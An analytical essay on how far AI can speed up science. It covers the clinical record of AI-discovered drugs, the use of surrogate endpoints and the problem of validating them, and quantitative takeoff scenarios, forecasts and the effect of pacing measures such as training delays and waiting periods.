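AI drug companies use fast experiments and predictions to choose their drugs, so the drugs' results in people give some evidence of how well these methods substitute for slower experiments.

The early steps of drug development have become faster. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars and stiffens the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from finding the target to choosing a candidate for safety tests took about 18 months. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports 12 to 18 months across 22 of the company's candidates, compared with a typical 2.5 to 4 years. Insilico says rentosertib reached its first human trial in under 30 months. *AI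 in Drug Discovery* puts the usual time from target to first trial at three to six years.

Human trials and review take 7.2 years, according to Sertkaya and colleagues' figures. If AI cut discovery from four years to 1.5, the total would fall from 11.2 years to 8.7, making the whole process only 1.3 times as fast. A higher success rate would matter more.

| | AI-discovered drugs | Industry average |
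|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 80–90% succeed | 40–65% |
| Phase 2 | about 40% | 29–40%, depending on the source |
| Phase 3 | too few to say | – |

The AI figures come from an analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues of drugs from companies built around AI. By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 had succeeded in phase 1, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. The phase 2 figure is based on only about ten drugs. If four out of ten succeed, the true rate could plausibly be from 12 to 74 per cent. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that much of the data came from the companies, and that they used the label "AI-discovered" loosely.

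Newer data look similar. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports a phase 1 success rate of 75 per cent for AI-enabled programmes at small companies, well above the rate for comparable programmes without AI. Phase 2 rates were about the same for both groups.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers the plausible explanation that phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. Scannell and Bosley's model would predict this pattern if AI companies had good tests for molecules but no better tests for diseases than anyone else. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an explanation that gives AI less credit, which is that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

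Recursion's drug REC-994 shows that promising results from fast tests may not lead to a working drug. Recursion found it by examining images of cells and tested it against a disease that causes malformed blood vessels in the brain. Early scans of patients looked encouraging, but the company dropped the drug in 2025 after the signs that it worked failed to hold up, according to ProMarket. ProMarket argues that AI has largely solved the problem of designing molecules but has barely touched that of choosing the right biology to target. That may be too pessimistic, because few phase 2 trials have finished and AI also chose rentosertib's target.

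The evidence for rentosertib is promising but limited. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that in a phase 2 trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. Lung capacity is a surrogate for survival. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in phase 3. PharmaVoice reports that this trial lasts 52 weeks, about two-thirds as long as the search for the target and molecule.

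No drug discovered by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Whether any has a positive phase 3 result depends on what counts as "AI-discovered". Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 36.5 per cent of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9 per cent for an approved rival (Campbell, *EADV 2026*, 2026). But IntuitionLabs considers the label contested because the drug came from physics-based computer modelling that began around 2016 and its target was already well established. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). By then the drug will have taken about 11 years, even with good computer models, a known target and a disease that shows results in 16 weeks.

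### The circularity problem

Researchers usually can't know that a quick test predicts a slow outcome until they have seen that outcome. They could check an ageing clock most convincingly with a drug that makes people live longer, but they want the clock to help them find such a drug. Scannell and Bosley point out that incentives pose a similar problem, because by the time a disease has enough good drugs to check its tests against, companies have less reason to do so.

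Substitutes are still useful, because one slow check can support many fast experiments. For example, a project that needs 20 results in a row would take 100 years if each result took five years the slow way, but 10 years plus the time for slow checks if each took six months with a substitute.

| How researchers check the substitute | Length of project |
|---|---|
| They don't use one | 100 years |
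| A new five-year check for every five results | 30 years |
| One five-year check at the start | 15 years |
| Existing records are enough | 10 years |

How often the check needs repeating depends on the model's domain of validity, physicists' term for the range of conditions in which it works. Scannell and Bosley want biologists to state this range for their tests. HIV levels have stayed useful through several generations of drugs, but torcetrapib fell outside the range in which cholesterol predicts survival.

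The best reply to the circularity problem is that people have already lived through many of the slow experiments. UK Biobank has blood samples from about 500,000 people who joined between 2006 and 2010, and it has tracked their health since. A researcher who proposes a new blood marker can measure it in those samples and learn within months whether it predicted who fell ill over the following 15 years or more.

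Comparing people with different versions of a gene can come closer to a randomised trial, because people get their genes largely by chance. In one American study, Black participants born with a broken copy of the gene *PCSK9* had 28 per cent less LDL cholesterol and 88 per cent less coronary heart disease over 15 years than those without one. Companies then developed drugs that block the protein this gene makes, and a large trial confirmed in 2017 that one of them prevents heart attacks. Across all diseases, drugs whose targets have this kind of genetic support are about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it.

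Ordinary medical records can sometimes stand in for trials too. In 2023, researchers reported using insurance claims to imitate 32 randomized trials. Their results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the real trials, and 0.93 for the 16 trials they could imitate closely.

Old records still have two weaknesses. They cover only the genes people happened to have and the treatments they happened to take, so they are least informative about drugs that do something new. Researchers also have few drugs to calibrate against. Scannell and Bosley propose checking new tests against a standard collection of drugs with known effects for each disease. If a disease has 20 such drugs and a test shows a correlation of 0.5, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.07 to 0.77. Measuring it to within 0.1 would take more than 200 drugs, and most diseases have far fewer.

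AI could search existing records for better surrogates almost immediately if hospitals and research projects gave it access, but it could not recover measurements that nobody took. Researchers running long trials today could help by freezing blood samples at the start and every year afterwards, even if they don't yet know what the samples will be used to measure.

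## What uneven speeds mean for takeoff scenarios

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Forecasters who agree about how good AI will get can still expect very different takeoffs, because they disagree about which delays AI can remove.

| Scenario | What speeds up | Delays it expects AI to overcome | Delays it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
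| Software-only explosion | AI itself, on existing chips | Scarce compute for experiments, long training runs | Building chips and data centres |
| A century of technology in a decade | Research in most fields | Limits on parallel work, scarce equipment | Slow experiments in some fields |
| Industrial explosion | Robots, factories, power stations | Shortage of workers | Construction times |
| Gradual change | AI's abilities quickly, its effects slowly | Very few | Laws, organizations, habits, trials |

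One scenario can lead to the next, but it doesn't have to. Chan and colleagues take a software explosion seriously, but they add that even AI far better than people at everything might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time.

### A software-only explosion

This scenario does not depend on animal experiments, factories or clinical trials. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's present compute could run the equivalent of millions of such researchers. At the current pace of efficiency gains, that workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the US took seven decades to grow that much.

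Besides the unsettled question of whether thinking can replace compute, the main obstacle is that a training run takes three months or more. Chan and colleagues see two ways around this. A company could keep improving the same model after its initial training, or train more efficiently to reach a given level sooner. If efficiency doubled, a three-month run would take six weeks. But a company that wants the best possible model has a reason to keep the run at three months and train the model further.

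Data could also run short, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers, but in biology they may need slower and noisier feedback from laboratories. A software explosion could therefore produce AI that is superhuman at code long before it is superhuman at medicine.

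### Three hundred years of progress in ten

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the best-known calculation for research as a whole. They use the growth equation with a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, values that Bloom and co-authors use for the US economy. Human research effort has grown by about 4 per cent a year, so technology should grow by

0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year

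Then they suppose that AI's research effort catches up with that of all human researchers and keeps growing fivefold a year for a decade, almost ten-million-fold in total. They call this conservative, because it assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI research does not feed on itself. Technology rises about 50-fold, which would take more than 300 years at 1.25 per cent. (Solving the equation continuously, instead of in yearly steps, gives 33-fold and about 280 years.)

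A ten-million-fold increase in effort buys only 30 times the usual progress because research keeps getting harder. The continuous version reduces to

years of normal progress = ln(1 + 0.03 × R) / 0.03

where 0.03 is λ times 4 per cent, and R is the effective research done in the decade, measured in years of research at today's pace. R comes to about 145,000. The logarithm appears because every 23 years' worth of progress doubles the research that the next year's worth requires.

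β has dropped out of the formula. It determines how far technology rises, but a higher β slows progress equally with and without AI, so the number of years stays the same. Anyone who doubts the result should therefore look at λ and at the fivefold growth, not at β.

The curve is super-exponential for only part of the decade. The doubling time of technology falls from 55 years to 18 months in the first five years, then settles at about 17 months. Ord expects AI research to follow a similar pattern, with a rapid acceleration followed by much faster exponential growth.

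### Adding a ceiling or a minimum wait

The calculation assumes that λ stays at 0.75 however many AI researchers there are. The next table changes only that assumption.

| Usefulness of more researchers | R | Normal progress in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| λ stays at 0.75 | 145,000 | 280 years |
| No benefit beyond 1,000 times today's effort | 1,160 | 119 years |
| No benefit beyond 100 times | 250 | 71 years |
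| Pace rises only with the logarithm of effort | 70 | 38 years |

A century of progress could still happen in a decade if research effort were capped at 1,000 times today's level, but not if it were capped at 100 times. These fixed caps are probably too strict, since the cap Trammell describes can rise.

MacAskill and Moorhouse test the logarithmic case and credit Trammell with the idea. Leaving out the rising difficulty of research, they find that technology ends up growing by 19.6 per cent a year, 13 times the 1.5 per cent in their baseline for this test. Even so, they concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear". The case is weaker than they concede, because technology grows by 19.6 per cent only at the end of the decade, and the average over the ten years gives 70 years of progress. Including the rising difficulty of research reduces that to the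 38 years in the table.

The minimum time experiments take also limits progress. By Amdahl's law, if half of each research cycle is unavoidable waiting, a field that needs as many successive steps as before can make at most 20 years of progress in ten. To make a century of progress in that time, unavoidable waiting could be at most 10 per cent of each cycle, so a five-year trial would have to finish in six months. For 280 years of progress, the trial would have to finish in about nine weeks. If AI halved the number of steps needed, these limits would double.

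MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly estimate that making a century of progress in a decade would take 1,000 times the research effort if experiments and equipment didn't hold research back. They raise this to 10,000 times to allow for those obstacles. The adjustment is sensible for scarce equipment, because researchers can get more from each experiment by thinking more, but it doesn't work for waiting time, which extra effort can't shorten.

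Their better reply is that the overall pace depends on the average field, not the slowest one. They argue that there could be a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still, provided mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields advanced enough. Whether that is right depends on how the fields are averaged. Suppose half of all fields go 30 times as fast and half don't speed up at all. The ordinary average is 15.5 times today's pace, which gives 155 years of progress in a decade. If the fields depend on each other with a θ of −1, as in Benjamin Jones's double bottleneck, the combined pace is only 1.9 times today's, which gives 19 years.

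The ordinary average is the right one for counting new inventions, including dangerous ones, because people can develop a new weapon without first curing dementia. The other average should be used to estimate how much people's lives will lengthen and improve.

### Robots that build robots

An economy today can't make good use of twice as many factories, because it doesn't have enough workers to staff them. If robots could do the work, factories could produce their own workforce and output could compound. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast that growth could be. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts from US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The tables show how much steel, electricity and machinery the economy needs to make more of these goods.

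If robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything, physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction times are included. If the economy reinvested half, output would double every 20 months. A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the growth rate, because a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

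The start would be slower because the economy now has few robots and few of the machines that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

Binder assumes no new technology, so the objection that ideas are getting harder to find does not apply. The same assumption makes the explosion exponential once it is under way.

Jobs that robots can't do would limit production less than they might seem to. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that almost anyone can learn the remaining task, so labour would run short sooner if the task were something like repairing chip-making machines, which few people can do.

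The weakest part of the argument is Binder's starting assumption that AI can do any human job, including controlling a robot in an unfamiliar place. Binder thinks current systems are not close to that. If such AI existed, doublings every one or two years would be plausible. The tables don't show when it will exist or whether governments would allow what followed, though Binder expects that some country always would.

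### How fast laboratories can grow

Research facilities have to be built too, and the more specialized they are, the longer they take. The US Department of Energy announced nine supercomputers, one with 100,000 Nvidia chips, and expected some to be running as soon as 2026, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The chipmaker TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and began mass production there in late 2024. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and recorded its first collisions in 2009, even though the tunnel already existed.

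Suppose laboratories grew as fast as electricity does in Binder's model, doubling by year four, again by year six, and then every year. After a decade there would be 64 times as many. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, research effort grows almost ten-million-fold over the same period, so about 150,000 times as much thought would go into each experiment. Experiments would be very well designed, but they would be far scarcer relative to thinking than they are now, so how well thinking can replace them would matter even more.

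More laboratories also add width and not speed, so they wouldn't shorten a series of mouse lifespan studies.

### The argument from flies and bacteria

Physical systems may be able to grow much faster than Binder's factories, since some living things already do. A pair of fruit flies can produce 200 offspring in ten days, which means doubling every day and a half. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat such organisms as a proof of concept that industry could eventually double in days or weeks. In a more speculative version, engineers would grow large numbers of fly-like creatures that merge and transform into working robots, as a larva turns into a fly.

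No law of physics prevents a complicated machine from copying itself within days using ordinary materials, so a doubling time of a year isn't a physical minimum.

But the flies' rate holds only while somebody feeds them sugar and protein that other organisms have already made. A robot factory would have to produce the equivalent inputs itself. *E. coli* that divided every 20 minutes for two days would outweigh the Earth several thousand times over, but Lenski's bacteria run out of sugar every day. An economy's growth rate depends on its slowest-growing essential input, and the essential inputs for Binder's robots would include power stations.

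A fly also makes only more flies, while a laboratory needs pure silicon, lenses, magnets and hundreds of chemicals, most of which no organism makes. Evolution took billions of years to produce an organism that copies itself this well. Designers could work far faster, but they would have to test their designs, and might need many rounds before the first self-copying factory copied anything.

Even a perfect self-copying laboratory would mainly supply more experiments, not faster ones.

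### Could robots or nanotechnology remove the waiting?

An optimist could answer that all these delays come from the limits of today's tools, and that superintelligent AI would invent better ones. The most ambitious candidate is atomically precise manufacturing, which MacAskill and Moorhouse describe as something like a 3D printer that can assemble almost any stable structure atom by atom. It might print instruments overnight and, eventually, tiny machines that repair cells. If those machines could repair the damage from dementia in an afternoon, researchers wouldn't need to wait 15 years to see whether a drug prevents it.

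I think the objection is right about part of the delay. Laboratories spend much of their time ordering materials, preparing samples and fixing equipment, and robots could remove most of that. Cells already contain machines that build proteins with atomic precision, so some form of the technology is possible.

However, someone has to develop these tools using the slower ones we have. Suppose a tool makes experiments ten times as fast. If it arrives after two years, the field makes 82 years of progress in a decade. If it arrives after eight years, the field makes 28. The first generation of the tool matters most for the timetable, and it gets the least help from nanotechnology.

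Better tools also can't speed up a process that is itself the object of study. A faster microscope, for example, doesn't make amyloid build up sooner. Repairing cells directly would help the patient at once, so there would be no wait to see a benefit. But doctors would still want to check for harms ten years later, as they do with CAR-T therapy.

### Change at the speed of institutions

The fourth scenario is the least dramatic. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an early version in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to include inventions as important as electricity. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the scenario in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November 2026. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think how fast society changes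 will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on AI's abilities.

They don't treat these delays as permanent. They say discussion often stops once someone points out that clinical trials will hold up AI's new drugs, when it should go on to ask how trials could become faster and what prevents companies from doing more of the testing by computer. A country that answered those questions well would move somewhat closer to the faster scenarios.

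They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with clearly checkable results and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Chan and colleagues, however, report that an automated system wrote a paper that passed review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. The two results are compatible, since workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference, and both may soon be out of date.

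This position fits what has happened in medicine so far, where AI has shortened the search for drugs but barely changed clinical trials. It fits mathematics and software badly, because those fields need little permission. It would also be a poor guide to an industrial explosion if one country allowed it and others felt they had to follow.

### Which fields speed up first

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields that can advance by reasoning or simulation, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive. The fields' cycle times suggest a more detailed order.

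| Order | Fields | What a round of research waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Already faster | Mathematics, software | Minutes or hours of checking |
| Next | AI research, computational biology | Computing time |
| Then | Microbes, enzymes, some new materials | Days of growth or laboratory work |
| Later | Robots, chips, energy | Months or years of building and testing |
| Later still | Drugs for diseases that progress quickly | Months or years of trials |
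| Last | Prevention, ageing, education | Years or decades of people's lives |

The order can change. A good surrogate endpoint can move a disease up the table, as virus levels did for HIV, and a ban or chip shortage can move a field down. Fields also help each other unevenly. Better software immediately improves the planning of a dementia trial, but the trial can do little to improve software within a decade.

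### Hazards before defences

Some dangers come from fields near the top of the table, while their remedies come from fields near the bottom. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject it into one person at a time.

If cases of a new virus double every three days, they grow a million-fold in 60 days, which is roughly how long Amodei thinks the COVID-19 vaccines should have taken. Designing a perfect vaccine on the first day would barely change this comparison. An attacker would also have to do slow laboratory work, which gives some protection, but the defenders' wait starts only after the outbreak, when that work is already done.

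The remedy is to do the slow work in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three measures that don't depend on knowing which virus will come: stockpiling protective equipment, installing germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors, and building systems that detect new diseases.

Cyberattacks are different, because attackers and defenders both work with software. Chan and colleagues think that risks and remedies could keep pace with each other in this area. An industrial explosion would be harder to balance. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival, including weapons.

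Human judgement may be the slowest defence. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the problem "asymmetric acceleration", because speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down everything else. If the last century's inventions had arrived ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part, believed the US government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

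AI advisers could help people decide faster, and Chan and colleagues note that AI might also speed up safety research. Governments will also get some warning if AI becomes superhuman in mathematics and hacking well before it does in everything else. But legislatures and courts follow set schedules, and someone would have to decide in advance to let them move faster.

### Forecasts from 2026

The recent forecasts concern AI's abilities and not the speed of science, so they give dates for the start of these scenarios at best.

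| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the best human AI researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
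| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), every author expects the first milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Before this update, Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, and he gave the milestone only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

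METR's assessment of Anthropic changed their minds most. From it, they calculated that AI was already making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent. Such a large surprise is a good reason to update their forecasts, but also to trust the models less. Their simpler extrapolations still point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But at the low end of METR's range, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

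The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction). Respondents estimated when most of the panel would agree that there was AI on sale that could do at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the expert's middle date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it would happen before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance that it would happen after 2065.

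Most of the gap of more than two decades reflects a real disagreement, not different definitions. Beating top experts at virtually everything is harder than beating 90th-percentile professionals, yet the AI Futures Project expects the harder milestone much sooner. The requirements for commercial release and the panel's agreement might account for a few years of the gap.

The panel recently underestimated AI progress on software. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability, but a model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030. If this measure doubled every 131 days, like the 50 per cent time horizon, it would reach eight hours by about November 2026. The survey also came before the mathematical results and METR's assessment. I would therefore give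 the panel's dates less weight, though its error on software doesn't mean it is equally wrong about every office job.

### What a six-week delay costs

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

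A six-week delay to a new model can set the whole project back by only two days, because the rest of the company's research continues in the meantime. Suppose the model would be ready on day 100, but the other work it needs before it is useful won't be finished until day 140. That leaves 40 spare days, which project managers call slack. Delaying the model by 42 days moves it to day 142, so the project finishes two days late.

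Waiting periods have a much larger effect, according to the same modelling. Under such a rule, a company has to wait a set time after developing a better model before using it for AI research.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

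A 14-day wait slows progress more than a six-week training delay because each new model has to get through the wait before it can help make the next one. Each loop therefore takes the full 14 days longer, and the delays add up over successive models. By Ord's theorem, a fixed waiting period for every improvement would also rule out singular growth, however clever the models became.

These are medians of very wide distributions, from a model that its makers had just found to be too slow. The 60-to-90-day estimate also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The exact number of days is not very reliable, but the comparison between the measures is more reliable because it depends mainly on which steps have to wait for others.
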